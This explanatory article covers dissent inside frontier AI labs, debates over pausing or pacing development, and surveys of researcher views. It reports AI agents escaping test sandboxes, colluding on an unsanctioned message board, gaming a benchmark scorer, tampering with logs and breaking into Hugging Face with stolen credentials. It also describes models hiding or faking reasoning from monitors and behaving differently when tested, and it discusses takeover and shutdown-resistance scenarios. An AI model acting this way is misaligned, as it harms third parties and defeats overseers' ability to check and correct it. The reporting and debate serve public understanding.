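# Internal dissent at frontier AI labs, including staff who argue that development should pause

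## What staff object to and how they can say so

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of their staff doubt that building more capable models is wise, and some of those want training to stop, for a time or until someone can show that the resulting models are under control. Others object to specific decisions, such as releasing a particular model or signing a contract with an army. Staff have objected by writing to managers, petitioning, talking to reporters and resigning, and the disputes became regular news during 2026.

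How much a count of dissenters means depends on how many people the companies employ, and that number has changed quickly. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on September 30, 2026, according to the registration statement it filed before listing its shares, which IBTimes UK summarised in *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of its staff had therefore worked there for less than two years. In March, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and aimed to have about 8,000. *OpenAI*, Palazzolo's (2026) organisation chart for The Information, still gave roughly 4,500 in July, so either the hiring had barely begun or one of the figures was out of date. Together the two companies employed about 10,000 people by the autumn, and more if OpenAI hired as planned.

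Google and Meta employ their AI researchers inside far larger corporations, so a company-wide total would say little about how many people work on AI. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* gives a partial figure for Google DeepMind, reporting that two British unions want to represent about 1,000 staff at its London office. All these headcounts include people in sales and product work, and far fewer staff see a new model during training.

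### How the models are made

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of building a model. Software uses enormous amounts of text and other data to adjust the model's internal parameters until the model predicts well what comes next. Most of a model's general knowledge comes from this stage. A call to stop training is mainly a call not to start the next pretraining run.

The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a reward, for instance passing a test. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article that draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates, Mills (2026) lists this method among the causes of both the recent jump in capability and the loss of control. A more capable model finds more ways to collect the reward without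 doing the task as intended, and some of those ways bypass safety guardrails.

Developers have had a partial check on this for some years, because many models write out their reasoning step by step before they act. A person or another program can read that text and catch a plan to break a rule. Researchers call the extent to which this is possible monitorability. The check works only as long as the written steps reflect what drives the model's behaviour, and Mills's sources say that the most advanced internal models show less of their reasoning or write false reasoning to mislead the monitor. The claim is serious, but the sources are unnamed and no measurements support it.

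Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of the research that produces their more capable successors. Anthropic describes such a loop in its share-sale filing. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026, and that Claude also runs experiments, generates training data and automates safety audits. The share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of its share of the research, since Anthropic's engineers still direct and review the work. But Anthropic acknowledges in the filing that using AI to build the next AI could pose a considerable safety risk, especially if it speeds up progress. The company says it is confident that its investments in safety will keep the risk manageable, and much of the dissent at the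 labs concerns that claim.

### The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face

An accident at OpenAI in July 2026 provided a concrete example of these worries. The company was testing agents, models that use tools such as a command line to work through tasks in many steps, on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI systems can exploit software flaws. The test involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model with a reduced tendency to refuse harmful requests, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The agents were supposed to stay in sandboxes, which are closed computing environments, but they found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the internet. They concluded that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, might hold the answers to the test. They then used stolen credentials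 to break into its servers, according to the Associated Press (2026).

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), came out on August 26. OpenAI released the findings of its internal investigation the same day (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

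The number of agents surprised people who had thought that only one or two were involved. *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, each in a separate sandbox, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had sanctioned. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), within four hours agents had developed a cheat that worked across ExploitGym. For days afterwards they worked together on ways to make the scoring program accept cheated results, and they tried to tamper with logs. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents joined it.

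The Indian Express reports that the attack lasted four days, and the Washington Examiner reports six. The longer figure probably describes the whole message-board episode. Greenblatt dates that episode to July 7–13, the period OpenAI had defined as the scope of the inquiry.

The agents' conduct looks like the reward-gaming that reinforcement learning can encourage, on a scale no one had planned for, but it is harder to establish from six days of access whether that training caused it. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI made no redactions that mattered to their conclusions beyond any noted in their report. This suggests OpenAI was candid about the transcripts, but it doesn't show what caused the conduct. The Decoder reported that METR later asked for outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data, and that it had by then documented 44 incidents in which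 agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results. Sceptics can fairly answer that a model with reduced refusals, working on a hacking test, is very different from the product customers use.

Staff statements since then often refer to the episode. Employees of several labs published an open letter within days of OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI later dismissed three safety researchers. One of them said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, but OpenAI denied that safety concerns were the reason for the dismissals.

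### Four demands, and a different kind of objection

"Slow down" can mean at least four things, and a person may want one of them while rejecting the rest.

Stopping training means building no models more capable than the current ones, at one company or at all of them. A pause is a stop that ends after a set time or once some condition is met. Some of the people who spoke to Mills argue that the companies should train no new models because researchers have no technical solution for controlling the most advanced ones. Others in the same debates think the problem can be fixed. The article does not give the number of people on either side, and its sources include people outside the companies.

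A company can withhold a model from release and still train at full speed, with staff using the model internally and building its successor. Mills reports a debate at both OpenAI and Anthropic over keeping future frontier models for internal use only. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The Hugging Face break-in supports this objection, because one of the models involved was unreleased and did its damage from inside a test. Recursive self-improvement strengthens the objection, since the internal model is the one that speeds up the research.

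Pacing means that the leading companies deliberately slow progress together, without necessarily halting it. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed industry-wide limits on development, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, promoted the proposal as the most important thing the company had published in a while. Anthropic's alignment lead, who heads work on making models behave as their developers intend, wrote in September that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe, and he quoted an essay on pacing by Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive. A company that promises to slow down only if its rivals do gives up little while they refuse. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share-sale filing, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does.

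The mildest demand is to build the means to slow down later. The 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to back an international effort to create tools for pacing AI development. As The Decoder points out, the letter does not call for a stop or a pause, so someone who thinks training should continue today can sign it without contradiction.

The demands also differ in who could grant them. A chief executive can cancel a training run or hold back a product alone. A coordinated slowdown requires competitors to agree, and the tools for a later one require governments. An employee who asks only for something that Washington and Beijing would have to agree on asks much less of the employer than one who wants next month's training run cancelled, even if the press describes both as staff who want AI to slow down.

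Other objections concern particular uses of AI. The largest recent case is at Google, which agreed to let the US Department of Defense run its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. According to Mint, the union campaign in London wants Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, restore a 2018 pledge against weapons work, create an independent ethics body, and give individuals the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. According to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer in London, resigned in October over current military contracts rather than speculative fears of an AI apocalypse.

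Google could meet every item on that list and still train the next Gemini as fast as its chips allow. Anthropic refused a comparable arrangement with the Pentagon, which then told the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products, but Anthropic still presents AI-accelerated AI research to investors as a source of its strength. Some people surely object to military work and also want a pause, but a signature against a contract isn't evidence that the signer wants a pause, so counting all military objectors as pause supporters would inflate the total.

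### Exit and voice

In his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two ways members can respond when an organisation goes wrong. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. A credible threat to leave makes an objection harder to ignore, while loyalty keeps people in place long enough to try objecting. The military dispute at Google shows most of the forms that voice can take at a lab, and critics of frontier training use the same ones.

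Staff objections begin in private. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner describes fighting the Pentagon deal from within. He lobbied Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and messaged the chief executive directly when nobody else was responding. He also proposed a framework, but it was never evaluated, and Google signed the deal. Dean, meanwhile, signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, a way of speaking out that is open to few employees. Turner's account gives only his side, but it records the attempts that usually stay hidden when someone resigns.

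Companies also provide formal channels. Google says it has dedicated routes for raising concerns and strict policies against retaliation, meaning punishment for raising them. Liguori told the BBC that colleagues feared for their careers and felt watched, according to IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals*. Both statements can be true, since staff will make few reports through a channel they distrust. Besides going to managers, employees may write to a company's safety oversight bodies, as the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed did after their dismissal. They can go further by whistleblowing, which means reporting danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it, such as a regulator. Where the law forbids the employer to punish the report, it is a protected disclosure.

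Staff can also act together, through petitions, a union or a strike. DeepMind employees have threatened research strikes, in which they would stop working on core products, including Gemini. These strikes would slow work on a frontier model, but their aim would be to change a contract, so strikers at a lab do not necessarily want slower AI development.

Outside the company, people speak under their own names in signed statements and posts on X, or anonymously to reporters. A name lets readers judge what the speaker is in a position to know. Anonymous speakers can say things they wouldn't sign, but outsiders can't check their jobs or count how many colleagues agree with them.

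Many staff resign without giving a reason, often to join a rival. Others publish an essay explaining why they left, as Turner did, or give interviews, as Liguori did despite contractual restrictions. A resignation is informative because the person chose to leave, which is not true of a dismissal.

Money also affects whether staff who object resign. Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on paper at the end of June 2026, and holders could not yet exercise a little under half of that value, according to IBTimes UK. An employee who resigns normally gives up whatever has not vested, so staying is weak evidence of agreement. But people who have already cashed out can better afford to leave on principle, and in April selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold about $4.66 billion of shares back in a tender offer.

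Hirschman worried that the members who care most about quality tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its most forceful critics. At a lab, a run of resignations over safety would leave a workforce less inclined to object, and a later survey would show less dissent even if nobody had changed their mind.

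## The arguments staff give for stopping, slowing together or continuing

People who leave a lab over safety and people who stay often agree about the danger. Neel Nanda, who still works at Google DeepMind as a research scientist, told the nonprofit Palisade Research on video that he thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that AI leads to human extinction. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, covers Palisade's interviews with lab staff. Staff who share Nanda's worry disagree about what a halt to training would achieve and what competitors would do in the meantime.

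### The case for stopping now

The argument for stopping begins with Paul Christiano's claim that reinforcement learning produces models that pursue the score itself. He worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, where he co-invented a training technique behind ChatGPT. He now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he speaks only for himself. In *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) report that models increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get high scores. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. Christiano doesn't think anyone can yet count on any of the proposed fixes.

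A model more capable than its supervisors is a larger worry than one that people can catch cheating on a test. The usual illustration is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's machine, whose only instruction is to make paperclips. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) gives a version in which the machine ends by converting all matter, including humans, into paperclips. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources, resist shutdown and stop people from altering the goal, because it cannot finish its task if someone switches it off. Such a system might hide its intentions, or persuade people to give it access to critical infrastructure, until it was too late to stop it.

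Bostrom's argument assumes a machine with one fixed goal, and it is far from obvious that reinforcement learning produces such a machine. Christiano's version assumes less. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would. The main differences, in his view, were that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. A sceptic can reply that those two missing elements are most of what defines a takeover. The agents were trying to beat a scoring program, and TimesLIVE notes that there has been no major case of AI intentionally harming people.

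The argument about oversight is harder to dismiss. Joe Benton, a researcher who recently quit Anthropic, said in an interview about AI systems that there is "no way to oversee them at the scale at which we're training them". In Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026), he added that if companies keep up the pace, nobody will see the problems fast enough to fix them. Tests of Astra, the model OpenAI launched in September, give his complaint some support. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning once it learned that someone was reading. Good behaviour in a test therefore proves little, and there is less written reasoning to check it against. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe.

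If each model is harder to check than the last and does more of the work of building the next, labs fall further behind on checking with every training run. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, an alignment research engineer at OpenAI, described the labs in his Palisade video as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused them of gambling with people's lives. Part of the complaint is that most of the people who would bear the loss never agreed to the risk, even if the odds are fairly good.

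These arguments leave open how long a stop should last. Christiano would probably slow development now, until the world has the security, governance and risk management to slow it more sharply later, which is milder than a halt. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has a fuller plan. Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the group would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and the Chinese government was set on racing, development would resume as slowly as it could without losing to China.

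Geoffrey Irving argues for a slowdown that a company could undertake by itself. He has worked for both OpenAI and DeepMind and is now chief scientist of Resolution, an AI nonprofit he co-founded. When the chief executives called for a coordinated slowdown in September, he told Reuters that their version of pacing amounts to "don't speed up a lot". He said the companies are overplaying how far this is purely a coordination problem, in which everyone would gain by acting together but nobody wants to go first. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he said. The Czech technology site SMARTmania paraphrases him as saying that the companies could stop unilaterally.

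David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, agrees with Irving that labs can slow down without anyone's approval, but he is less sympathetic to them. In Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, he takes their appeals to government as requests for protection from competition. Irving and Sacks are right that no law obliges a company to start its next training run, but that doesn't settle whether one company stopping alone would make anyone safer. Alex Turner, who left DeepMind over its Pentagon contract, argues in NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World* (2026) that OpenAI should slow down on its own and Anthropic should slow down more. He adds that no single lab can fix the problem, so the United States and China will have to coordinate.

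### The case for slowing together

The best-known plan for a joint slowdown comes from the head of a lab. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) writes that he was convinced by the Hugging Face break-in and by AI's drastically faster progress since roughly the summer, which came mainly from recursive self-improvement. He thinks a swarm of agents that was just as misaligned but more capable could have caused catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. By September 2027, readers will be able to judge whether the danger arrived as fast as he feared.

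Amodei proposes three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents, and examines the training process as well as the finished model. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others.
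2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, because competition law may treat an agreement among rivals to slow down as collusion. Amodei wants a waiver at the very least, according to Hindustan Times.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

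The essay calls for pacing, which its author says "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He expects progress to still seem fast.

Much of the essay's case rests on what researchers could do with the extra time. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive in significant ways. Studying them to prevent later failures would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can now study these failures directly. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to The Indian Express'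 *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would spend the time on more careful day-to-day operations, alignment, longer testing, and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model.

That figure of a year or two is a judgement. Lifland and his colleagues think that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, even with AI speeding up safety research. The American lead over China is much shorter than that. If Amodei is right about how long alignment will take, American companies might be able to slow down among themselves and stay ahead. If Lifland is right, a domestic slowdown would use up the lead before the work was finished, so safety would require an agreement with China, which would otherwise be a hoped-for last step.

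The proposed measures would also produce a much shorter delay than the year or two Amodei hopes for. At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that includes a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland ran the proposal through his group's model of AI progress, generously assuming that the rule took effect in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of wide distributions, and nobody can yet test the model, but they suggest that a waiting period alone would achieve less than half of the shortest delay Amodei hopes for.

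OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have added an argument for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In an essay described in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*, they wrote that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. More time for alignment work would not resolve this concern, so the limit would have to hold however well safety research went. Slowing development would not by itself set such a limit.

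Some outsiders distrust the motives behind these arguments. Aiden Gomez, the founder of Cohere, a smaller AI company, asks whether a handful of dominant Silicon Valley firms should get to write the safety rules for the whole world. That is a fair question, and a lab could address it by letting someone else draft the rules, but it does not bear on whether the models are dangerous. Some staff support preparing for a slowdown without taking a view on that danger. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, as saying that he does not know whether or when it may be necessary to slow AI development, only that failing to plan for it would be negligent.

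### The case for continuing

The fullest defence of continuing by a named insider is also Amodei's. In the same essay where he asks for speed limits, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues briefly that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the benefits are great, and he says he believes AI can be built safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, he writes, it would stop. He has more at stake in this conclusion than almost anyone, since his company had listed its shares two weeks earlier, so the argument has to be judged on its reasoning and not on his authority.

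The main claim in the case for continuing is that a careful lab at the front is better than a careless one. Amodei argues that the chance of disaster isn't fixed. Several actors can build powerful AI, and the risk depends on how they train it, how well they can look inside it, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that does these things well can also lead others to do the same, which he calls a race to the top. For example, he says many recruits join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in it.

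The mechanism is plausible, and an outsider could check it by asking recruiters at other labs. But Amodei concedes that being ahead also accelerates the whole field, and he says in a footnote that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully. Zvi argues in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that races towards superintelligence to set an example also induces others to race. If the example is still inadequate, as he thinks Anthropic's is, the trade is a bad one. Even if careful companies are good to have, the argument for leading holds only if the extra influence of being first rather than second outweighs the extra speed. Nobody has measured either effect.

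A related argument is that safety researchers need frontier models to work on. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies this, since a researcher in 2023 could not have studied how an agent swarm deceives its graders. This is a good reason to be glad that today's models exist. It supports building the next ones only if they will fail in new ways, and those failures are also the danger of building them. Rodriguez points out that companies could stop building more powerful models tomorrow while researchers kept studying the current ones and customers kept using them.

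Her point also reduces the harm of delay without eliminating it. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is true, each year of delay would lead to many deaths. Rodriguez thinks today's models could still transform medicine, so a pause would forfeit only what more capable models would add. How much they would add depends on whether new treatments are held back by the software's intelligence or by the time that trials and manufacturing take. Amodei himself proposes going slower, which means accepting some of this harm.

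Among less senior staff, the argument is usually about the person's own job. Nanda told Palisade that he would leave DeepMind if he didn't believe that his work directly reduced the risks, SMARTmania reports. That can be a good reason for a safety researcher to stay at a company that ought to stop development, but it has little bearing on whether the next training run should go ahead. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, encouraged viewers of her own interview to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her.

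### How much weight the extinction forecasts can bear

The most developed objection to acting on these fears comes from outside the labs. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor (2026) argue that people's estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe, known as "p(doom)", "launder vague intuitions and fears through a facade of quantification". They first published this objection in 2024 and reissued it in 2026, when talk of p(doom) had become common in politics. If someone announced an 80 percent chance that aliens would land within ten years, listeners would ask for evidence. People often don't ask for evidence when they hear a number for AI risk, because most of the probabilities they see elsewhere come from a tested method.

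Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build a useful quantitative model of human extinction by AI, and that policymakers should therefore treat estimates of that risk as guesses. They also argue that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They do not accuse forecasters of trying to mislead, and they approve of forecasting in general. Narayanan advises a long-running panel of experts who make predictions about AI.

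A forecast of extinction is also hard to score. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecasting more accountable by asking for an objective measure and a deadline, and then waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, notes that waiting is not a fully satisfactory way to test a prediction that everyone will die. Tetlock is now part of a project that asks AI systems to forecast smaller disasters too, down to the loss of a thousand lives, because people can observe those and learn from them about larger ones. The systems' forecasts of the chance that AI kills about a tenth of humanity are under 0.5 percent by 2030 and under 5 percent by 2050. These figures are far less alarming than Nanda's 10 percent, but they are no better tested, so the lack of a validated method is as much a reason to reject them as to reject his.

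The case for stopping still has support without its probability estimates. Neither Benton's complaint about oversight nor the record of what the agents did in July depends on them. Narayanan doubts sudden catastrophe for a separate reason. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he told Mounk that many bottlenecks lie between a more capable model and a large effect on the world, so he expects the effects, good and bad, to take decades. This is persuasive about hospitals and law firms, which adopt technology slowly. It is less persuasive about accidents inside the labs, which can happen without adoption, as when OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers.

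The principle about legitimacy also applies more strongly to some proposals than to others. A law that halts AI development would restrict people who reject the beliefs behind it, so its supporters owe the public an explanation better than a guess. This objection applies to Amodei's proposed legislation but largely not to Irving's demand, because a company that cancels its own training run restricts nobody else.

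### The race argument as a two-lab game

Executives who say they cannot stop alone rely on a claim about competition. Rodriguez argues that during each week of a pause, a rival can release a better model and use it to win customers, investors and the best researchers. The signers of the July open letter wrote that every company and every country is under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The simple example below uses invented numbers to show when this reasoning holds.

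Suppose two labs must each decide whether to pause or race without knowing what the other will do. The value of each outcome to a lab reflects both its commercial position and its share of the danger.

| | The rival pauses | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Your lab pauses** | 4 | 1 |
| **Your lab races** | 3 | 2 |

The best outcome is for both labs to pause. A lab that races alone gets 3, because it gains a lead but also faces the danger it creates. A lab that pauses alone gets 1, because it faces nearly the same danger and loses its customers.

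Let *p* be the probability that the rival pauses. Pausing is worth 4 if the rival pauses and 1 if it races, which averages 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*. Racing is worth 3 if the rival pauses and 2 if it races, which averages 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pausing is therefore better when *p* is above one half. At *p* = 0.7, pausing is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7. At *p* = 0.3, pausing is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3. Two labs that both want to pause can therefore both race because each doubts that the other will pause. Lack of trust is the only obstacle in this example, and outside evaluators who can confirm that a rival has paused might remove it.

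If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5, racing averages 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than pausing whatever the rival does. Trust no longer helps, because even a lab that is certain its rival will pause does better by racing. Both labs race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by pausing. Pausing becomes the better choice only if the values change, such as through a penalty worth more than 1 for racing. Companies in this situation could sincerely ask for a law that binds them.

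Irving's position corresponds to a different change to the table. Suppose that racing alone is again worth 3, but that a lone pause cuts the shared danger enough to be worth 2.5 to the lab that pauses, instead of 1. Pausing now averages 4*p* + 2.5(1 − *p*) = 2.5 + 1.5*p*, while racing still averages 2 + *p*. Pausing is ahead by at least half a point for every value of *p*, so a lab should pause even if it is certain that its rival will race. However, a rival that keeps racing also benefits from the reduced danger. If that raised the value of racing alone to 5, pausing would be better only when *p* was below one third, and each lab would hope that the other paused.

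Which version resembles the real contest depends partly on how much a lone racer can gain. The Business Times quotes Amodei as saying that a six-week delay is very substantial when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The gain is modest if a lead of a few months soon disappears, but it could be enormous if AI that builds AI lets a small lead compound, in which case racing alone looks more like a 5. The gain also depends on how much of the danger the racer expects to suffer. An executive who thinks his own lab can build the technology safely sees less to lose, so optimism about alignment makes a race more likely even among people who all want to avoid a catastrophe.

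How much a pause by one company reduces the danger depends on what it pauses. Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while research continues, postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. A 14-day waiting period before using new models for research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, if a company observed it throughout the period of rapid progress. These estimates suggest that a brief delay to pretraining does little, but they don't cover a leading lab that stops, which is what Irving has in mind. If Mowshowitz is right that a leader makes others race, a leader that stopped would relieve some of that pressure. A pause might also spread to other labs if good practices spread by example, as in Amodei's "race to the top".

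The remaining unknown is what rivals will do. Rodriguez recounts that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety framework to say that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A rival with that policy is more likely to race when others race. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since delayed training runs on their own, so there is evidently some chance that a competitor will hold back.

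But real labs have more than one rival, which makes it harder to trust that all of them will pause. If each of four rivals would independently pause with probability 0.8, the chance that all four pause is about 0.41. If a single racer is enough to spoil the pause, that is below the one-half chance a cautious lab would need in the original game. American companies may find a Chinese developer's conduct the hardest to verify. Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips, which reduces what a Chinese lab could gain by racing alone. Lifland's group would have the United States pause first and see whether China responds.

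## Surveys and interviews

There is no representative public survey of staff at the frontier labs, so nobody knows how many of them agree with the colleagues quoted so far. The larger surveys cover AI researchers in general, and the interviewers who have reached lab staff have talked to only a few dozen people. Any estimate of how common doubt is inside the companies therefore relies on people who mostly work elsewhere or who volunteered to talk.

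### Asking lab staff directly

The closest thing to a staff survey is an anonymous questionnaire from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI company employees. AIWI developed it with Coventry University and opened it to anyone who works at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what keeps them from speaking up, how concerns are evaluated, and which channels they could use. AIWI has promised a report but has not yet released any results.

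When the results arrive, they will probably reveal more about employees' reluctance to speak up than about their doubts over AI development, because the topics AIWI lists don't include whether a company should be building more capable models. Participation is voluntary, so employees with grievances have more reason to respond than contented ones, while very frightened employees may stay away despite the precautions. The precautions also make the sample harder to judge. Respondents need not name their employer, and AIWI records no IP addresses, so it screens out impostors partly with questions about trivial details that only an insider would know. These precautions are sensible for a group that studies fear of speaking up, but they would make it hard to tell if, for example, half the replies came from one company.

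*The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI founder Karl Koch, describes an earlier AIWI survey of lab employees and conversations with more than 100 governance researchers. That work also covered the barriers facing potential whistleblowers.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with 25 leading researchers at universities and at labs including Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve models with advanced coding or research skills for internal use.

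The researchers voiced this high level of concern almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in. But the interviewers sought out prominent people, and 25 of them cannot represent thousands of employees. The researchers also disagreed about remedies, and some explained why a given remedy might be worse than the problem. The academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers about explosive growth in AI capabilities, which is a reason not to substitute surveys of academics for surveys of lab staff.

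### The AI Impacts survey

The most widely quoted figures on what AI researchers fear come from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has run its survey four times since 2016. It collected the latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, during the public argument over pacing. The answers are a year and a half older than the events many readers connected them with.

Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business site, describes how AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers. AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at one of five leading conferences or in a leading journal. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10 percent, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

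AI Impacts asked respondents for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (the English wording of the 2023 round). The mean answer was 18.3 percent and the median 10 percent. Of the 1,489 people who answered this or one of two other versions of the question, 51 percent gave a probability of at least 10 percent and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

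The mean is well above the median because some researchers gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that answers in the 2023 round ranged from 0 to 100 percent. The wording also covers more than extinction. A researcher who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future would also give a high number, so headlines about an 18 percent chance of extinction overstate the result.

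The median rose from 5 percent in 2023 to 10 percent a little over a year later, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. The change in the median may partly reflect how people answer such questions. They tend to pick round numbers, so a modest shift of opinion can move the middle respondent from 5 to 10.

The researchers split almost evenly on the pace of development. AI Impacts asked which global pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic. Thirty-four percent chose a faster pace, 29 percent the current one and 34 percent a slower one. Support for a "much slower" pace rose from 5 to 9 percent between the two rounds. A clear majority, 72 percent, wanted more safety research.

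The survey can't isolate the views of people at frontier labs. AI Impacts thinks they are probably underrepresented, because the labs publish less and less at the venues it drew its list from. Portfolio's detailed account gives no separate results for industry. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which surveyed people working on AI safety and ethics, also reports that industry researchers were underrepresented relative to their influence.

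It is hard to guess how including the missing lab staff would change the results. They might be more worried, since they see the newest models first and those interviewed in 2025 took explosive growth more seriously than academics did. But they have also chosen to build the technology, and people who think that is reckless have good reason to work elsewhere, so lab staff may be less worried.

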